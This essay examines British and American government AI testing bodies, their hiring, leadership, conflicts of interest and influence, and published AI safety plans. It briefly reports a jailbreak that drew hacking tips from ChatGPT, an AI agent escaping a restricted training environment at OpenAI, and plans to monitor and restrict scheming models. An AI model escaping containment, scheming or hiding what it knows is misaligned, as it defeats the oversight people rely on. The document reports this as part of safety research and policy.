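Britain recruited technical staff without first passing an AI law for them to enforce. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, he announced an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute, a research organisation inside the science department, tests leading AI models, often before release, and advises ministers and officials on the risks.

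### An exception to the hiring rules

British law normally requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the institute told the Commission that it was competing for some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The institute's department argued that the work was urgent and that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

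The Commission agreed to try what it called class approvals. A department usually needs the Commission's consent for each exception at senior pay. A class approval covers several such appointments in advance, before the people have been chosen, as long as the department keeps to agreed conditions. The institute's conditions specified the types of role and the selection process, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. The scheme started with a small number of posts, and the Commission expanded it as the institute's reporting improved.

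The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 of the institute's appointments between April and October 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer and two software engineers. The list covers people paid roughly as much as a civil service director or more. A post can qualify on salary alone, so the engineers may not manage anyone. All 15 appointments were temporary and for 24 months, so the institute will have to replace these people in 2027 or find another way to keep them.

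Candidates for technical jobs usually submit a CV and a short statement, then take a technical interview, a coding test at home, and two to four more interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. Non-technical candidates also have several interviews. Most technical jobs call for substantial experience of machine learning, but the institute says that some of its most valuable recruits knew more about another subject, such as cybersecurity. Many technical posts are open to people of nearly any nationality, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

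The Commission says it has since extended class approvals to other organisations, but does not name them. Its 2025 list also includes school-improvement advisers, academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers lent to the competition regulator. These cases are weak evidence that anyone has copied the institute's arrangement, because all were secondments, which fall under a different exception, and some may have used an older kind of approval for people a department has already named.

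Australia, Canada, France, Japan and several other countries have more openly copied the institute itself by setting up similar bodies. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, visited Australian government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the next year.

### Pay and growth

In February 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that 23 new researchers had joined since October. By May it had more than 30 technical staff, and by mid-2026 more than 100, according to its *About* page. Sources differ on its total staff. The New York Times put the number at roughly 100 in May 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the appointment of one of the institute's strategists, describes the institute growing from dozens of staff to hundreds in two years.

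The institute started with £100 million and now has £66 million a year. The New York Times puts its total government backing at £360 million and contrasts this with the roughly $10 million that the equivalent American centre was due to receive in 2026.

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. This is well above what the EU's AI Office advertised, but far below what leading companies often offer. Someone who turned down $1 million a year for the institute's top rate would give up about $1.6 million over a 24-month appointment. The New York Times reports that many staff left multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty" in government. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

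Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision to sell "expensive" but right.

These sums are losses to the people who moved. An engineer who would otherwise have worked on making a chatbot more popular took nothing away from safety research by moving. Geoffrey Irving, however, was already doing safety research.

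### Who does what

Most of the institute's directors have come from government. The first, Oliver Ilott, had run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to the government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, interim director from 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* adds that he had led an AI research laboratory, which gives him the most technical background of the three directors. Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, is a political adviser who founded a consumer technology company. He had led Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

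Under the directors, Leung was chief technology officer until September 2026 and Irving was chief scientist until he left that year. The research directors have included Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both professors. Research teams work on particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and manipulation of people's views, or on remedies such as alignment and better safeguards. Separate teams handle policy, strategy and operations, with staff from Downing Street, the national security agencies and start-ups.

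Officials and researchers are less separate than their job titles suggest. Nate Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, worked on the government's response to Covid and its scheme for housing Ukrainian refugees before he joined the taskforce that became the institute. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he went on to set the institute's research strategy and lead its technical research and evaluation teams. By then he had worked alongside researchers for longer than the one or two years that Collins and Evans mention for fieldworkers. His case shows that an official can get such a job, but not how well he chose between projects, because the institute has published no account of which ones he turned down.

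### A chief technology officer from international relations

Leung trained as an engineer at the University of Auckland and then studied environmental policy at Cambridge. According to Rhodes House's *Jade Leung*, she went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship in 2016, planning to study how to assess water, energy and transport systems, but turned to AI instead. She did her doctoral work in Oxford's politics and international relations department and was interested in how private firms help to govern a technology with both civilian and military uses, according to the university's *Showing articles associated with Jade Leung*. She also managed partnerships for the AI governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. By 28 she had her doctorate and led governance at OpenAI, as Monk reports in *A CHAT WITH... DR JADE LEUNG*.

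Jade Leung's earlier career was not in machine-learning research, but the institute made her its chief technology officer in May 2024. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The institute's technical staff roughly tripled while she was chief technology officer. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build the institute's research capability and programme of work, though a farewell announcement was unlikely to criticise her.

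Her record is good evidence against a rule that every senior technical post must go to a leading researcher. Much of her work was recruiting, setting priorities, dealing with companies and explaining AI to ministers, which few laboratories train people to do. She had also worked among specialists for several years, part of that time at a company that built the models. She probably had a good deal of interactional expertise, and her engineering degree gave her some technical grounding.

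But Leung could rely on Irving and the research directors for technical judgements. Irving advised the institute's teams on statistics and on how to bring out a model's full capabilities in a test, where a mistake might make a dangerous model look harmless. Without him and the directors, Leung's appointment might have gone badly. Nobody can say whether a machine-learning researcher would have done better in her post, because there is no second British institute with one in that post to compare.

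### What Irving gave up

Irving has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he co-led work at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks, then led a team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024.

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving gave two main reasons for his decision. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to know about the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the rest of AI safety, particularly senior researchers. He wanted more safety researchers to follow him, but not all of them. Locke_USA had argued for policy work on similar grounds in 2022. Irving had asked many people for advice, and all but one thought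 the institute was the better choice.

He also felt uneasy working at the companies, because safety work there speeds up AI progress as well as making AI safer. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases but found that argument hard to live with, so leaving was partly a relief.

At the time, Irving thought he was setting research aside to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, he called that "a bad take". He had assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do needed a company's models and computing power. Some of it does, such as running full-scale reinforcement learning or examining the inner workings of the most advanced models. But he found much more room for independent research than he had expected, and came to think that company safety teams were pursuing a fairly narrow range of strategies.

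At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. The rest covered other topics, including forecasts of AI's progress. By the end, 20% concerned alignment and the rest was broad advice across most of the research teams. He also took part in policy discussions with lawyers and civil servants throughout. He kept doing research, but spent a growing share of his time on other people's projects.

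A researcher like him therefore gave up less than a simple choice between research and planning suggests. His estimate may be too favourable, since both essays invite readers to apply for jobs at the institute. It would also apply less well to someone whose research depended on a company's largest models.

Irving's move was temporary, too. He left for family reasons and returned to the San Francisco Bay Area to found a nonprofit for alignment research. The nonprofit's announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, names Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the institute's alignment team among the founders and says that more of the team would join them. The team had run a £30 million programme of alignment research. A researcher who goes back after two years in government gives up far less research than one who leaves for good, but the government has to find a successor. In his essay, Irving urged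 experienced research directors to take over his job, and in autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute was inviting expressions of interest in a research director's post.

Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She remained vice-chair of the institute and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Within a few months, the institute had lost both of its best-known technical leaders as full-time staff.

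### From test to decision

The clearest results of the institute's tests are the changes companies make in response. Davies's team broke through the safeguards of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and tells the institute what it has done. This process needs skilled testers but no decision by a minister.

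The institute's effects on government are harder to trace. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. In tests that spring, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need. Irving reported that the Mythos results attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. Neither he nor The New York Times named a decision that followed from them.

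He gave a more specific example from his first days in the job, when officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. There a researcher contributed directly to policy, but he drew on what he already knew rather than on a test. He wrote of the institute's less public influence, "I assure you it is happening." Readers have to take his word for it, since the institute shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

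The best-documented advice came in November 2026, when the institute's directors warned Burnham about the growing risks in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They also wrote that safety methods had serious limitations and that no reliable evidence showed these methods would be good enough for much more capable systems. They were highly uncertain but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control them.

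Burnham quoted that conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The same day, he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. As part of the plan, the institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

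The institute clearly influenced what the prime minister said, but it is less certain that the letter changed what he did. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that weekend, and a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry had just forced services offline. The Budget had already put another £500 million into a package that included testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences. Officials had probably been preparing the committee and the compact for some time, perhaps on the institute's earlier advice.

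The institute got the prime minister's attention without a famous scientist. A political adviser and a career official signed the letter and took its judgement to him, though researchers presumably supplied much of the evidence. Both signatories knew how to write for him, and Burnikell had led the technical teams.

### Advice without power

Burnham and the companies can both ignore the institute's advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on goodwill. In 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access to models before release, although companies had agreed to this at Bletchley.

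In September 2026 the White House asked leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer count on early access, and recommend that it put more effort into work that relies less on such access, such as supporting private testing firms and studying ways to verify facts about AI systems. They consider its technical staff its most important asset and warn against spreading them across too much work.

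Access is incomplete even when companies cooperate. The New York Times reports that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train and create their leading models, while the institute says its partnerships give it privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if some companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Researchers might need those details to judge why a model behaved well in a test.

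The government declined to give the institute binding powers when members of both houses asked about them in 2025. Ministers answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That leaves unclear who would act if the institute found a model too dangerous to release. The EU's AI Office has the power to act in its own market. In mid-2026, the British institute had more than twice as many technical staff as the office's safety unit had staff in total, but it would have had to persuade someone else to act.

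Legal powers might make companies less willing to show the institute their unfinished work or discuss their mistakes. They would also require more lawyers and investigators, and closer scrutiny from Parliament, with which the institute has already had some trouble. In September 2026, Byrne complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a request made in July to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

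## The United States' AI testing centre: experts, company ties and turnover

In November 2023, at about the same time as Britain set up its institute, the US Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute on President Biden's instructions. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Like the British institute, it tested leading AI models but could not force a company to hand one over. It has since changed its name twice, and by early November 2026 it had gone more than three months without a permanent director.

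### An alignment researcher as chief tester

Elizabeth Kelly, who became the centre's director in February 2024, had been an economic adviser in the White House. According to NIST, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, added five people to the leadership in April, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety.

Christiano is the alignment researcher who doubted in 2018 that views on alignment explain most disagreements over strategy. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he previously ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. In an early experiment, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated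 robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Companies later used the method to turn raw language models into chatbots that follow instructions.

In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical work. Its best-known problem, which Aaron Scher recommended to beginners in 2022, is how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. If people have trained the AI to give answers that look right to them, it may say the diamond is still there, because that is what the camera shows them, even though it has the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a training method that would reliably produce the honest answer.

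Christiano's government job was more practical. He was to design and run tests of frontier models (the most advanced ones), especially for abilities that matter to national security, and to advise on how to run such tests and reduce the risks. In December 2024, for example, the American and British institutes reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best other model they tested. This work is technical AI governance more than strategy, because the testers measure what a model can do and other officials decide how to respond.

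Christiano's move therefore set back alignment theory more than testing. He had also launched a project to test companies' models, but it had become a separate organisation, METR, before he left. ARC's theoretical research continued under Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, and in October 2024 ARC published an overview of its programme. This doesn't show how much further ARC would have got with its founder. But ARC had only a handful of researchers, so losing Christiano probably hurt it more than losing Irving hurt DeepMind.

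Raimondo said that the institute needed the country's top talent. But in March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing at least two unnamed sources, that NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared that his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. He had also published an estimate in 2023 that there was a 22% chance of AI taking over. Bias from beliefs is harder to remove than bias from investments, which can be sold, as Ian Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic. But such beliefs would be a poor reason to exclude someone, because most people who have studied the risk long enough to test for it will have formed an opinion of its size.

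Christiano had a formal tie to a company too, as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board. He stepped down to join the institute.

### A new administration

Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. That month the administration planned to dismiss 497 of NIST's probationary employees, according to Lawfare. Federal staff are typically on probation for their first year, when they are easier to dismiss, and most of the institute's staff were still in that period, according to Fortune (2025). A government can therefore quickly lose experts it has just recruited, but this time the institute survived and Christiano stayed.

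In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still evaluate models, working with agencies including those in defence and intelligence. The US Department of Commerce said it would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

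Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, reports that many people still thought the centre had some of the best technical talent in Washington. But company reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The American centre had less than a third of the British institute's staff, however, and may have found vulnerabilities that were not made public.

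### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre. His research suited a testing body. He co-wrote MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that companies used for years to compare their models. At OpenAI he led a study of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people may one day have to do. His team trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually did much better than its supervisor but worse than if it had learned from correct answers.

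Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure, partly out of antipathy to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* also says his ties to the company were the cause. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that Burns was still going through the joining process when the Commerce Department picked someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

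The government gave no fuller explanation, so the evidence for the Anthropic motive comes from press reports. The timing fits that motive, since the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*. But Mitchell cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos.

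Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, trained as a neuroscientist and had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. That office funds much of the country's physics research and oversees ten national laboratories. Fall came close to Collins and Evans's idea of a manager with referred expertise from a different science.

Fall had the administration's approval, which Burns lacked, but little influence. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer, Fall's staff seem to have tested the models days before they went offline, but the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders in which the tests mattered little. The same month, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. At least one still came out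 in July, a joint assessment with Britain's institute, which found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. An official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment was always intended to be temporary, but the department had not mentioned this when it announced in April that he would be the next director. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Lutnick for an explanation, said in one paragraph that Fall had resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him.

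Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. He also remained head of NIST, a job he had started only three weeks earlier. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found that the department still had not named one.

By then much of the authority had moved to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the post, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under the two men. The centre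 also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. In June the testers had been too far from the president's advisers to affect the decision on Anthropic, so working closer to them might help. But it would also be harder to give unwelcome results to officials who are negotiating with the companies, especially for testers who can't publish.

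### A seat on OpenAI's board

Christiano also gained a new tie to OpenAI, a company that the centre tests. Some time after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI and can require the company to hold back a model. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

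He remained at the centre as a senior technical adviser. The foundation announced that he would take no part in anything related to OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. Staying out of OpenAI matters alone would not have been enough, because a bad result for Google or Anthropic could help OpenAI. Someone who tests rivals' models also sees them before the public does and learns how the government looks for dangerous abilities.

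But testing models was the work the government had hired him for in 2024. The centre could still ask him about methods and safeguards in general, as long as the question didn't involve OpenAI or a particular evaluation. In 2024 he had dealt with the conflict by giving up his position at Anthropic's trust. This time he kept both positions, so the government lost the part of his work where his knowledge was probably most useful. Even while recused, he also still knows what he has learned about other companies' models.

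The appointment may still reduce risk overall. Christiano can now help to stop a release by OpenAI, a power the centre did not have over any developer. Board service also normally takes much less of a leading researcher's time than a full-time job. The foundation said it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, but outsiders will find it hard to tell how often he does, since boards usually deliberate in private.

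### Company ties as a price of expertise

People with current knowledge of frontier AI have mostly acquired it at the companies that build it, because the methods are secret and the computing power is expensive. A government that hires them is hiring people who own shares in those companies and have friends who still work there. Sometimes it also inherits the company's political enemies. Measuring opportunity cost in research hours leaves these problems out.

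The argument for hiring people from AI companies despite their ties is that outsiders miss problems, as the American aviation regulator's engineers did with Boeing's software. Someone who recently helped train a frontier model would have a better idea of whether the version a company submits for testing is likely to behave like the one it sells, and which questions about training the company would rather avoid.

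Federal law already bars officials from matters in which they have a financial interest unless they get a waiver, so a recruit may have to sell shares. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials out of specific matters involving a company they left within the past year, unless their agency decides it needs them.

In an invented example of such a recusal, a centre tests 20 models a year, four from each of five companies, and a specialist has to stay out of tests of one former employer's models, leaving 16. An academic without ties could work on all 20, but would contribute more only if they were more than 80% as useful on each test. On work that depends on inside knowledge, they might well be less useful than that. The comparison is less favourable to the specialist if the tests they miss matter much more than the others. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos was the model that most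 worried governments, and a director who had to avoid the company's affairs would have left it to a deputy. If the recusal covers every test, as Christiano's does, the specialist contributes nothing to testing.

People who want to exclude experts with company ties can argue that rules about former employers don't cover future ones. Kelly came to the institute from the White House. After leaving, she joined Anthropic, which had made a testing agreement with the institute, to lead work on socially beneficial uses of AI. There is no sign that she favoured the company while in office, but any official who might want a job in the industry has a reason not to offend it. A long ban on joining the companies afterwards would address that, but it would also put off many of the people the government most needs. The centre can't easily make up for such a ban with higher pay. Transformer puts its 2026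 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. That total would pay only 15 people the $1 million a year that leading companies often offer.

Rivals' trust is a more immediate problem, since American companies submit their models voluntarily. A company may hesitate to show an unreleased model to a body that employs a member of a competitor's board, whatever that person has promised. The EU was stricter and barred people with current ties to such companies from its scientific panel. It can more easily do without them because its AI Office can legally demand documents. A testing body without such powers depends more on insiders to know what to ask, and on the companies' belief that those insiders are impartial.

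Selling all his shares and staying out of every decision about Anthropic would not have protected Burns, because the reported objection was to the company itself. Other ties to the industry were acceptable. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, was a venture capitalist who had received waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while keeping some investments. A researcher considering a government job therefore has to guess which companies will be in favour when they arrive.

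That uncertainty is a stronger reason not to move the best researchers than average ones. In the earlier example of a team of ten, the useful share of the work had to rise from 50% to 56% to justify making an average researcher the planner, or to 71% for the star. Now suppose the planner has an even chance of losing the post before achieving anything, and the planner's research for the year is lost either way. An average researcher who kept the post would then have to raise the share to 61%, and the star to 93%. Someone dismissed after four days could return to research before the year ended, but leaving one job and finding another can take months, as Abram Demski found when he left MIRI.

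Christiano's record suggests that putting experts in technical posts below the director could partly remedy the turnover. He arrived with past ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and with views that some of his colleagues distrusted, yet he outlasted Kelly, Burns and Fall. One likely reason is that a post like his attracts less attention when the government changes. Britain's institute has a similar arrangement, with directors mostly from government. That would not have prevented Fall's departure, however, since he was the kind of director this arrangement calls for.

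In mid-2026, Congress was considering a more general remedy, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's duties into law and allow it up to $20 million a year. Transformer expected the added stability to help the centre attract talent. The bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority.

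## Safety plans written by technical researchers

Researchers can also plan without taking a government job, by publishing what they think companies and officials should do. This usually takes them away from research for days or weeks instead of years. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published such a plan in January 2025. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI proposed limits on AI, based on a measure their chief scientist had put forward.

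### A plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) thought it plausible that an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027 without any loss of ability, and that companies could be running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers by 2028. He argued that even people who expected slower progress should give this more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough reason to have a plan.

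He intended the post to be low-effort and wrote that the plan had "almost no theoretical grounding". His main aim was to provoke better plans. The eight people he thanked for comments were technical safety researchers. Most were at Apollo or at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against their users.

Hobbhahn knew of a few public plans. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, had written a checklist, and Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker, had published a list of measures in 2022. Hobbhahn thought both were too slight for the stakes, though he accepted that neither was meant as a full plan. AI companies had also published safety policies, which he welcomed but thought too vague. He wanted companies to publish everything except their secrets, so that governments, academics and the public could find mistakes. He didn't expect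 them to, because companies are cautious about publicity. He also suggested a prize for the best plan, and a contest for better plans followed that July.

He wrote his own plan for an imaginary company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to do what he says, as long as it delays the company by no more than three months. He set two minimum goals. First, nobody should be able to steal the company's most capable model, and the model should not be able to copy itself out. Second, the earliest AI that greatly speeds up research must not be "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. The company could then have this AI do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in under a year, and use the results to make its successor safe.

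Hobbhahn sorted the measures into two layers. He thought any plan without the first layer would very probably end in catastrophe. That layer consists of keeping models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitoring their reasoning and actions, restricting models that might be scheming, learning how scheming develops, testing, and security. The second layer includes better training methods and basic research, along with two non-technical measures. Hobbhahn thought companies should explain their safety reasoning to staff, outside experts and the public, and that everyone in them should put safety first, to a degree that he thought only armed forces might have achieved.

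He acknowledged the limits of his knowledge, asked for a security specialist to improve the security part, and noticed that some of his demands might conflict. For instance, he wanted companies to keep models' reasoning readable even if this doubled running costs for ordinary uses and raised them up to fivefold where the stakes were high. A company that refused to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay this much.

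Plans benefit from corrections by technical readers. One reader who liked Hobbhahn's plan doubted that every measure in its first layer was essential, since readable reasoning and good monitoring would probably be enough to catch the first scheming AI. Hobbhahn conceded the point about wording. He said that omitting a measure would create a risk he considered unacceptable, but that this risk could still be far below certain catastrophe.

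### What the plan left to governments

Hobbhahn assumed that governance would not change much. Some of the companies' voluntary promises might become compulsory, with outside audits, but there would be no major treaty and no big new law in the United States or Britain. A commenter pointed out that this assumption leaves the outcome mostly to the companies and to researchers who can influence them. It also excludes any work that would make the US government more likely to step in, or to do something useful if it did.

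The commenter listed what a plan centred on government might contain:

- demonstrations of dangerous abilities;
- briefings for senior policymakers, by people chosen for the job who have practised answering objections;
- a decision about what the other companies should do if one gets too far ahead to catch;
- preparation for emergencies, so that officials notice urgent risks and respond well;
- ready-made proposals for the day governments become worried, such as a joint international project or ways to verify that companies and countries obey the rules.

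The commenter thought Hobbhahn's assumption was reasonable but far from certain. The US government had suddenly taken an interest in AI after ChatGPT, and it had passed sweeping security laws soon after the September 2001 attacks. An unpredictable new president was also about to take office. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to read such a plan.

The assumption that governments won't act in time makes sense as a worst case, because a company needs to know what to do if no law passes. But planners can affect whether it comes true. Suppose governments have a one-in-five chance of acting in time, and a year of briefings would raise it to one in four. Under a plan that treats the chance as zero, those briefings have no value, so nobody following the plan will hold them.

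The plan also depended on governments more than the assumption suggests. Hobbhahn expected the US government and its armed forces to protect the leading AI project from spies and hackers. He also hoped for, but did not discuss, "sufficiently good international AI governance", which somebody would have to bring about. He did include demonstrations for policymakers, the first item on the commenter's list.

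Hobbhahn narrowed the question on purpose, so this is weak evidence that technical people overlook politics. The choice of reviewers probably mattered more, because eight safety researchers were well placed to find a mistake in the monitoring section but less likely to ask who would brief a senator.

His forecast was fairly accurate. By December 2026 there was no treaty, and neither the United States nor Britain had a national law regulating frontier AI. As the commenter thought they might, governments had instead acted through American state laws, the EU's new enforcement powers and the Commerce Department's sudden order to Anthropic in June 2026. A plan for such a moment might have given the US government's testers more influence on that order.

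Later plans do cover governments, and technical people wrote some of them. The treaty that MIRI's governance team drafted in November 2025 starts from a coalition led by the United States and China, and much of it concerns verification because neither country would trust the other. Dario Amodei, who was an AI researcher before he became Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Hobbhahn has also spoken in the US Senate about misaligned AI, according to a notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026).

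### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders, unlike Hobbhahn, could carry out part of their plan themselves. On 6 September 2026, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of continuing at that pace. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He wanted voluntary promises to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

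The same month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a restricted training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI argues that this shows companies need shared rules, because otherwise the cautious ones fall behind.

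Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, set out the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their background is in running and building companies more than in safety research, and they took the measure from Pachocki. The first of their two principles is that superintelligence should be limited in how capable it becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more able. The second is that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before going past each threshold.

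As Constantin points out, the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a commentary under the same title, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki had been more specific a week earlier.

### Perplexity

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, so the model did as well as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4. Its perplexity is the inverse of 1/4, which is 4, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among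 four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

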